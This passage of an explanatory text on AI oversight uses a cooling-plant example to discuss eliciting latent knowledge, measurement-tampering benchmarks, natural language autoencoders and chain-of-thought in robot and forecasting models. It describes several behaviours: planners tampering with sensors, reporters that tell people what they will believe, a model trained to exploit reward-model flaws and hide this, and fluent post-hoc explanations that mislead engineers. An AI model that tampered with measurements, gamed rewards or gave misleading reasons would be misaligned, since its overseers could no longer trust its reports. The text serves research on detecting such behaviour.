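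A simulator would give the engineers both. They could run the controller on a simulated plant with a misplaced thermometer and train a probe to recognise when the reading differs from the true temperature. They could then remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the controller still closes the valve. If the valve stayed open, and removing random directions had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the controller was exploiting the misplaced thermometer in the simulator. To use the probe on the real controller, they would also need it to work on real sensor data. It might not, since the redshift predictors failed when the images came from a different telescope.

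## Training a translator from internal states to language

Engineers have to label each property themselves when they use probes, and name each feature when they use sparse autoencoders. They could instead ask a reporter, which is a model trained to answer questions in words about what another model internally represents. The main difficulty arises even with a single yes-or-no question.

### A stuck thermometer

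Suppose the cooling plant has a water tank that a coil should keep at 60 degrees, and workers may open the tank only when it is cool, meaning below 65. The forecasting model predicts that the tank's thermometer will read 60 in half an hour. This prediction can come true because the coil is working, or because the coil has failed, the water is at 80 degrees, and the thermometer has been stuck at 60 since the morning.

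The model predicts the same value for this channel in both cases, but it also has to predict the other 199 channels. Hotter water slightly warms the pipes downstream and changes how much power the pump draws. If the model predicts these small effects well, its activations must differ between the two cases. An engineer looking at the readings would see a steady 60 and nothing alarming elsewhere.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives its name to the general problem of training a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that the predictions don't show. In the paper's example, a vault contains a diamond, and an AI system searches for actions after which the cameras will show the diamond in its place. Some of those actions protect the diamond, and others replace it with a fake or tamper with a camera. A model that correctly predicts what a camera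 will show after tampering must in some sense have taken the tampering into account.

At the plant, a planner that searched for a good thermometer reading could exploit a stuck thermometer, just as the robot hand exploited its camera. If the engineers got an honest answer to "Is the tank cool?", they could reject the plan even if they couldn't follow how it worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

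The obvious approach is to collect plant histories in which people are sure about the tank, and train a reporter on the model's activations until its answers match theirs. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The honest one, the "direct translator", finds where the activations represent the tank's real temperature and answers from that. The other, the "human simulator", predicts what a person looking at the readings would believe and gives that as its answer.

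| History | Tank | Person's label: cool? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 60, everything works | Cool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermometer reads 80, everything works | Hot | No | No | No |
| Thermometer unplugged and reads −40, pipes clearly hot | Hot | No | No | No |
| Thermometer stuck at 60, faint traces elsewhere | Hot | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the first three kinds of history correctly. Both reporters get all of these right, so they have the same loss, and training on these labels doesn't favor either one. The engineers want a reporter for the fourth kind, where the two disagree.

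Wrong labels make the problem worse because they would lead training to favour the human simulator, which copies people's mistakes. Suppose that in ten of 1,000 training histories the thermometer was stuck and nobody noticed, so the label is wrongly "yes". Each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99%. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, so its average loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.010. The honest reporter matches 990, but its loss on each of the other ten is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, which raises its average to 0.056.

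Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, since the tie between the two reporters is enough to worry them. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Such a situation shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce the honest reporter, but gives no estimate of how often it would produce the other one, so engineers at a real plant might still get the honest reporter.

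The argument also changes somewhat for a sensor-trained model. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a clear failure only if the model understood the question, for example because it can predict how people talk about diamonds. The plant model has never encountered the word "cool", so a wrong answer might only mean that the reporter had learned the word badly. The plant model also lacks the ready-made account of what people believe that a human simulator could use in a language model. This lack gives little protection, because a very short rule imitates the engineer well: answer "yes" if the thermometer reads below 65 and nothing looks broken.

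### Penalties and better labels

One proposed remedy is to add a complexity penalty to the reporter's loss. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas an honest reporter only has to find a few concepts in the activations. If both score equally on the labels, the honest reporter therefore has the lower loss.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the honest reporter has to translate from whatever concepts the predictor uses. If the plant model represented the tank as thousands of small volumes of water, the reporter would have to combine them all. Beyond some predictor size, imitating the engineer is simpler than translating. With a rule as short as the one above, this could happen at a relatively small size.

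Another remedy uses the order of the model's computation. The model presumably works out what is happening in the tank before it works out what the thermometer will show. An honest reporter could therefore read activations from an early stage, while a human simulator needs the predicted readings, which come at the end. Developers could penalise a reporter for how much of the model's computation it relies on. They could also penalise the reporter's own computation, so that it doesn't redo the model's work from the inputs.

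Christiano and colleagues answer this with the example of a careful robber. He first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond later only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is there, but it isn't yet certain whether he will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what is true or what people will believe will therefore sometimes finish earlier than an honest one. Similarly, once the thermometer at the plant sticks at 60, the engineer will believe that the tank is cool, whatever the coil does in the next half hour.

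Engineers could also improve the labels by deliberately creating faults. One of them could secretly disable the thermometer, let the tank heat up and record the truth, while a colleague saw only the readings. A reporter that imitated the colleague would then make mistakes in training. Christiano and colleagues consider the same strategy for the vault. Their counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks for every fault a person could have planted. This reporter scores perfectly in training but misses a fault that nobody could have thought of.

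That objection matters less for a forecaster at a cooling plant than for a powerful planner in a vault. Thermometers fail in fairly few ways, and maintenance staff know most of them. A planner that searches through millions of actions could come across a type of failure the staff don't know. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

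*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of the problem experimentally. In measurement tampering, a system manipulates several measurements at once so that a task appears to have succeeded. Each example in the paper's four datasets has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detector never sees in training. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the true outcome. In the untrusted part, all the measurements may be positive even though the outcome is negative, a case called a fake positive.

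The simplest dataset consists of short Python programs inspired by the vault in Christiano and colleagues' report. A "protector" and a "robber" each change the vault's contents, and three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check, and rewritten code fakes the other two measurements. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are fake positives.

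The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to find the truth in its activations without using any true outcomes from the untrusted part of the data. One method, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements are positive and the third is negative, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to tell such examples from ones where the measurements agree, then applied it to examples where all the measurements are positive.

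This method could suit the plant because none of its steps requires words. Suppose the tank has three thermometers. The probe could be trained on days when only one stuck, and it might then recognise a day when all three had stuck. But if the thermometers share a power supply and always fail together, there are no such days to train on.

Results varied a great deal between the datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
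|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three checks of the vault | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What three checks by an auditor would find | Three probing methods beat the baselines, but the best was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | Two methods beat the baselines, but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
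| Correctness of computer functions | Whether each test passes | No method beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on how well the methods did with the vault. They write in one passage that none came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, and in another that four did. The failure on computer functions is easier to explain, because the language model was poor at predicting both the test results and the truth, so its activations may have contained little useful information. In the last two datasets, failed tampering also leaves no strong evidence.

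Roger and colleagues created all the tampering themselves and didn't train any system to avoid detection. The language models had learned from text or code before the experiment. The idea should carry over to a model trained on readings, but these results don't show how well it would work.

### Natural language autoencoders

A more recent method reduces the dependence on people's answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that they trained at the AI company Anthropic. One, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activations. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average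 of

|h − R(V(h))|²,

the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8 on the fraction of variance explained, the same measure as r² for the chess probes.

This objective avoids part of the problem with the tank because it doesn't reward the verbaliser for agreeing with a person. If the activations differ between a cool tank and a stuck thermometer, a text that reads the same in both cases makes the reconstruction worse, though perhaps not by much. If the difference accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by at most 0.01. The existing autoencoders already miss 20% to 40% of the variance, and the fact that matters most for safety could be in the missing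 part.

### How the researchers tested the text

Nobody has a correct description of a model's activations to compare the text with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect tests.

The first evaluations tested for facts that the activations could be expected to contain. On five of these, the texts generally became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, rose from 83% to 86%.

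One case resembles the stuck thermometer. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of how internal features influenced the answer supported this. The texts therefore helped people find a case where a model's internal estimate differed from its instrument's reading.

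The researchers tested whether the texts describe something the model uses by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the text for the end of the first line indicated that it planned to finish with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most completions ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

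In another test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit contained no words the model might just have repeated.

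They also checked the text for hidden codes by rewording it, a test researchers use on chains of thought. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French each made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect didn't grow during training.

The texts contain many false statements, such as that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular set of royal records. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than those about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers checked these statements against what the model had just read, but they would have nothing comparable for checking a claim about what the model believes.

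The most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score AI responses, and to hide that it did so. It had learned about the flaws from invented research documents. Using conversations and the verbaliser's texts, language models acting as auditors could sometimes identify this cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. The choice of layer mattered, because texts from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring models.

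Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned verbalisers into reporters that answer specific questions. This is closer to asking whether the tank is cool, but it worked less well. Simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points, and some answers were confidently made up. The researchers suspect that a question, unlike an open request for a description, gives the reporter material for a plausible story.

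### What the method borrows from language models

Reconstruction doesn't determine what the words mean. Suppose π swaps "the tank is cool" and "the thermometer is stuck" wherever they appear. Change the verbaliser so that it writes π(V(h)), and the reconstructor so that it undoes the swap before it reads. The new reconstruction is

R(π(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

exactly as before. Every report about the tank would be the opposite of the truth, and the loss would not change. If the swap covered all the synonyms as well, the paraphrasing test would not reveal it either.

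Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on language models to give the words their ordinary meaning. Both the verbaliser and the reconstructor begin as copies of the model under study, which already uses words. The verbaliser still wrote nonsense at first, because it had never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both models on pairs of activations and summaries. To make the summaries, they cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be attending to there. This warm start alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. In some early runs without it, the text turned into gibberish even as the reconstruction improved.

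A copy of the plant model can output only 200 readings, not text, so the engineers would have to use an ordinary language model as the verbaliser and another as the reconstructor, and connect both to the plant model's activations. They would also need sentences for the warm start. A language model could write these from the readings, for example "the tank has been steady at 60 degrees all morning". But that sentence describes what a person looking at the readings would believe, so the verbaliser would start out as a human simulator.

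Training on reconstruction might push the translator to mark the difference between a stuck thermometer and a cool tank, since the activations contain that difference. But nothing would make it use the word "stuck". It could instead add "notably" to its sentences whenever the thermometer was stuck, and the reconstructor would learn what that meant. Sentences from the maintenance book would be a better starting point, because technicians wrote them after looking at the equipment, but there might be only a few hundred.

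For a related reason, Sheffield and colleagues don't count such texts as readable when a model reasons through them. They argue that if training optimises the words to preserve the activations, the text will "very plausibly just become an arbitrary representation" of those activations. They don't find autoencoders particularly concerning when people use them only to inspect a model.

Training puts similar pressure on the words in both uses, though, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code in their autoencoders too. They have not seen this happen, but the quality of the writing declined steadily during training. The autoencoders started with words that already had the right meanings, and a penalty limited how far the verbaliser could drift from its starting point. For the plant model, the same penalty would keep the verbaliser close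 to sentences that were already wrong about the stuck thermometer.

### Translation without paired examples

People have learned to translate between human languages with few or no paired sentences, so pairs may not always be necessary. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) study translation without pairs mathematically in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They consider a large collection of untranslated messages in an unknown language, such as whale calls. They don't assume the animals discuss the same subjects as people or that the two languages have a similar structure.

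They assume that a limited set of candidate translators includes a correct one, and that a language model can judge whether a text in the human language is plausible. The correct translator should seldom produce nonsense, while a wrong one should produce it fairly often, so the learner can reject candidates whose translations make no sense.

A simplified version of the argument shows how much data this takes. Suppose there are N candidates, and each mistranslated message has a probability α of coming out as nonsense, independently of the others. A candidate that mistranslates a share ε of messages produces no nonsense in n different messages with a probability of at most e^(−αεn). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most N times as large. To keep that chance below δ, the learner needs

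n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (αε).

If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a candidate, ln N is about 693. With α at one half and both the allowed error and δ at 1%, about 140,000 messages are enough. If the learner had correct translations to compare with, it would catch every mistake, so α would in effect be 1 and it would need about 70,000 messages. Learning without those translations therefore only doubles the data needed. The messages must all be different, which is why the result is more useful for complex languages than for simple ones. The bound also doesn't account for computing time, and nobody could test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one at a time.

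At the plant, the activations for each snapshot would replace a message, and 140,000 snapshots take only 97 days to collect. A plausibility check could quickly rule out a translator that reported a tank at −200 degrees. But "the tank is cool" and "the thermometer is stuck" are both plausible, so α is tiny for the mistake that matters, which is confusing the two. If one such mistake in 1,000 led to nonsense, the same calculation would require about 70 million snapshots, or 133 years of logs.

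The human simulator would be especially hard to eliminate because its reports are what a sensible person would believe. Tanks whose thermometers read 60 usually are cool, so a language model judging plausibility might rate the simulator's reports above the honest ones. Longer reports could help, since a week's account that described the tank as cool throughout might contradict itself when it described the hot pipes downstream. This would work only if the faint traces in the other channels grew into something a person would find odd. Otherwise, someone has to supply a label by measuring the tank with a second thermometer.

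## Adding written reasoning to systems that work on sensor data

A translator trained afterwards has to put into words activations that were never tied to language. Developers could instead have the system write its reasoning before it acts. The cooling-plant controller might write "demand will rise at six" before it closes the bypass valve, so an engineer could read the reason in time to stop the command. How much this helps depends on where the controller learned language and whether the valve setting follows from what it writes.

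### Three designs

One design pairs sensor records with written descriptions, such as a day of readings with a technician's note that the condenser was dirty. Training makes the activations for each record and its own description similar, and those for mismatched pairs different, as CLIP's training does for images and captions. The system can then pick the sentence that best fits a new record, but that sentence describes the plant and doesn't give the controller's reasons.

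In another design, each training example contains the readings, a written reason and a valve command, in that order. The controller learns to write the reason before the command, so the reason can influence the command.

Developers can also start with a language model, convert sensor readings into a form it accepts, and then train it further. *TimeSense* (2025), for example, presents language models that analyse and describe time series (sequences of measurements over time).

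| Design | Where the words get their meaning | Is the system still sensor-trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Pair records with descriptions | From the people or programs that wrote the descriptions | The controller is, if its own training used no descriptions |
| Write a reason before each action | From the reasons in the training examples, plus any text the model learned from earlier | No |
| Attach sensors to a language model | From the human text it learned from before it received any readings | No |

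Robot developers combine the last two designs. The maze models learned a search notation from examples alone, but they had 500,000 records and a tiny vocabulary. A few thousand sentences about valves would teach a controller very little English. Developers who add written reasoning are therefore mostly avoiding a sensor-trained controller rather than finding a way to oversee one.

### Robots that write before they move

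A vision-language-action model is a language model that also takes in images and that developers have trained further to output robot movements. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, OpenVLA, to write text before moving a robot arm. The model restates the task, lists a plan, names the current step and gives a reason for it, chooses a movement such as "move left", and gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. This raises its output from 7 tokens per step to 350.

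With a familiar camera view, the arm succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% when the same model was trained without reasoning. With an unfamiliar view, the figures were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about plans and steps reached 48% with both views. Much of the benefit therefore came from tying the text to what the camera showed.

The training data came from 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered the arm remotely. The recordings did not include the operators' reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues had to supply reasons afterwards. A program worked out the direction of each movement from the next four time steps, pretrained models described the scene and located the objects, and Google's Gemini wrote the plan and a short explanation of each movement. Because Gemini was given the movements but not the operators' reasons, its explanations could differ from those reasons.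 For example, an operator might have moved the arm left to avoid a cup, while Gemini wrote that the carrot was on the left.

The same method would cause trouble at the cooling plant. A language model that had to explain why a valve closed at three in the morning would probably write that the building's demand was about to rise, whether the controller was preparing for the morning or exploiting the badly placed thermometer. A controller trained on these explanations would learn to give the acceptable reason in both cases.

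The text was still useful for finding mistakes. When the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, the model's reasoning showed that it had mistaken a hammer for the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and carry out another, but they found that the text and the movements often correlated strongly.

Changing the written reasoning could also change how well the arm performed. On the hardest tasks, where the arm had succeeded only 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to fit the remark, and the arm kept the corrected text for five steps. The success rate rose by 48%, apparently meaning percentage points. Models without written reasoning received the same help through their instructions and benefited less. This is good evidence that the written reasoning can drive the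 movements, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the plans and positions written alongside them.

### Leaving out the reasoning at run time

Writing 350 tokens before each movement is slow, so *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether robots need the text while they work or only while they learn. One method, reasoning dropout, leaves the reasoning out of some training examples so that the model can also act without writing. Another first trains a model to write reasoning, then trains it only to act. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

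| Model | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning before acting | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout, writes nothing at run time | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Learns to write reasoning first, then only to act | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Never trained on reasoning | 67.4 | 50.5 |

In simulation, reasoning dropout kept almost all of the gain of about nine percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the 90 simulated tasks were too uniform. The written plans and object names for a given task hardly varied, so the model could memorise what they contributed.

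On the real robot, the model with reasoning dropout kept only about ten of the 27 points. Without the text, it picked up wrong objects or hit obstacles more often. Writing down an object's position or a reason for moving higher could plausibly prevent such mistakes. The 17-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. The eight-point gap between full reasoning and the model that learned reasoning first is less certain, since each model had only about 111 real attempts.

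The researchers also gave some simulated models up to 300 empty "thinking tokens" in place of reasoning. These models did slightly worse than the ones never trained on reasoning, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. However, in some of their examples, the model wrote down incorrect or invented details and still completed the task.

Together, these results suggest that the text influences the robot's movements on varied, unfamiliar tasks but is barely needed on familiar ones. This fits the earlier distinction between tasks for which a model needs its written steps and tasks it can finish inside its layers.

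Developers have a strong reason to drop the written reasoning, because it slows the robot down. Even on faster hardware, the full-reasoning model ran at only 1 to 1.2 steps a second, while models that wrote nothing ran at three to four. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe another way to train a model on written reasoning and leave it out later. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) confines the reasoning to training. A monitor that reads chains of thought would have nothing to read from such a robot, even though the robot had learned from thousands of them.

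### Language models as forecasters

A system built on a language model doesn't necessarily use what the model learned from language. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting systems built on language models and made three simpler versions of each. One had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block. They compared the versions on 13 datasets, using two measures of error.

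At least one simpler version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for a system called Time-LLM, in 22 for CALF and in 19 for OneFitsAll. Each comparison included three simpler versions and one original, so if all four were equally good, a simpler version would come first in about 19 or 20 of the 26. The OneFitsAll result therefore shows only that the language model made little difference, but the Time-LLM result is hard to explain by luck.

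Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, while its simpler versions averaged about 250,000 parameters and two minutes. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the order of the readings, which hurt the performance of the systems with language models no more than that of the simpler ones. They therefore found no sign that the language models' skill with word order had carried over to the order of measurements.

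Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that such tests were too small. They trained systems built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 55 datasets together and tested them on ten of these and seven new ones. They compared three versions, one with a pretrained GPT-2, one with a GPT-2 that started from random parameters, and one with no language model. The pretrained version had the lowest error in 71% of the tests, compared with about a third expected by chance.

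The pretrained language model helped most when the statistics of the data shifted over time. On NASDAQ data, one design had a mean squared error of 0.735 with the pretrained model and 1.854 without any language model. On road traffic data, which shifts less, the same design did better without a language model. Leaving out the text prompts made forecasts worse, especially for new datasets. But the prompts contained statistics about the readings as well as background information, so this result doesn't show how much the meaning of the words contributed.

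Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, think the meaning contributes little. They retrained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a forecaster. With full retraining, a model that started from random parameters needed 6.8 times as many steps as the pretrained model to reach the same error. The pretrained model also reached a lower error, though its advantage was greatest early in training.

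Roger, Legate and colleagues tested what had carried over by feeding ordinary encyclopedia text to the model before any retraining. They turned its activations at each token into a single number, using weights chosen to make the resulting curves resemble real measurements. Across 1,920 passages, the closest matches included 686 different time series, compared with only 54 when random parameters replaced the pretrained ones. They conclude that learning from text had already organised the model's activations in ways that suit trends and repetition.

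The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It also cautions that experiments that remove a language model and change other parts at the same time don't isolate the value of the language training. For oversight, why pretraining helps matters more than who is right about accuracy. If a forecaster can benefit from language training without using the meaning of any word, a language model inside the plant controller is no evidence that the controller reasons in words.

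### Agreement between reasons and actions

A simple way to check written reasons is to count how often they match the actions. Suppose a driving model writes "a cyclist is pulling out, so slow down" and then brakes. Its developers could review 1,000 of the model's written reasons and might find that the car's action matched in 950 cases.

Two different models could reach this 95%. One uses the text to decide to brake, while the other decides directly from the camera image and separately writes a sentence to match. Rewarding agreement in training wouldn't necessarily turn the second model into the first, because a model can improve its score by changing its sentences without changing its driving. A high score therefore doesn't show that the text has any effect on the driving, although a low score would show that the text is unreliable.

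### Editing the reason at the cooling plant

To find out, the engineers have to change the written reason and nothing else. Suppose the controller wrote "The building's demand will rise at six" before it closed the bypass valve halfway. They could test this reason on a copy of the controller:

1. Give the copy the same readings as on the night in question.
2. Replace its sentence with "The building is closed tomorrow, so demand will stay low."
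3. Let it choose a valve setting from the readings and the edited sentence.
4. Repeat this for many nights, and also try rewordings that keep the original meaning.

If x stands for the readings, z for the original reason, z′ for the edited one and a(x, z) for the resulting valve setting, the effect of an edit is

|a(x, z′) − a(x, z)|,

averaged over the nights. Suppose that rewording moves the valve by two percentage points on average. If the change of meaning moves it by 35, the controller is using what the sentence means. If it also moves the valve by only two, the stated reason probably has little to do with the command.

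The edit shouldn't mention a valve setting, because the controller might copy it. It also shouldn't contradict the readings, because a well-functioning controller would then ignore it. Tomorrow's closure is a good choice because the readings up to three in the morning can't show whether the building will open.

The correction experiment with the robot arm comes close to this test, but people wrote those corrections to help, and the researchers measured whether the arm succeeded, not how far its next movement changed with the same image. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) kept the images and instructions fixed and edited a few features in a robot model's activations, which turned the model's predicted movement towards a different object. This shows that such controlled edits can work on robot models, but it tests internal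 features, not written reasons.

Even a controller that passes might respond to both the sentence about demand and the thermometer, exploiting the latter without writing it down. The engineers could check for this by keeping the sentence fixed and changing only the reading in channel 37. If the valve then moved a lot without explanation, something important would be affecting it without going through the text.

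### Explanations that fail the test

An engineer who gets no explanation for a strange command knows she has to investigate, but a fluent explanation can lead her not to. Similarly, in a study by Kambhampati and colleagues, chains of thought made participants more likely to accept wrong answers.

Suppose the controller gives 100 unusual commands a year, ten of which exploit the thermometer. Without explanations, the engineer sends someone to measure the pipe after one in five of these commands, and on average she catches two of the ten exploits. If plausible explanations lead her to check only one in 50, she catches an average of one exploit every five years. These numbers are invented, but the same kind of loss occurs whenever the explanations sound equally good for legitimate commands and for exploits. Explanations that a language model wrote after the fact would tend to have this fault.

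Adding written reasoning can be worthwhile even if the reasoning fails the test. The simulated robots with reasoning dropout succeeded nine percentage points more often than those never trained on reasoning, and a more capable controller may make fewer ordinary mistakes. Developers can also read the reasons in the training data and remove bad ones before the controller learns from them.

Language training may also leave concepts inside the model that people can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examined two robot models that output only movements. The researchers estimate that training for action had rewired fewer than a quarter of the neurons they studied, and many of the others still corresponded to recognisable groups of words. In simulation, activating neurons associated with "fast" produced movements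 about 28% larger on average than activating those associated with "slow". An engineer could look for similar features in a controller built on a language model, though a feature for "low demand" would need the same tests as any other.

A controller trained with reasoning dropout could also write its reasons on request, for example during an inspection. Engineers would have to run the edit test while the controller is writing too, and they couldn't assume that the result held when it worked silently. The simulated robots succeeded about equally often with and without the text, so a company that wants a fast robot could leave the text out, but the text may not explain why the robot moved.
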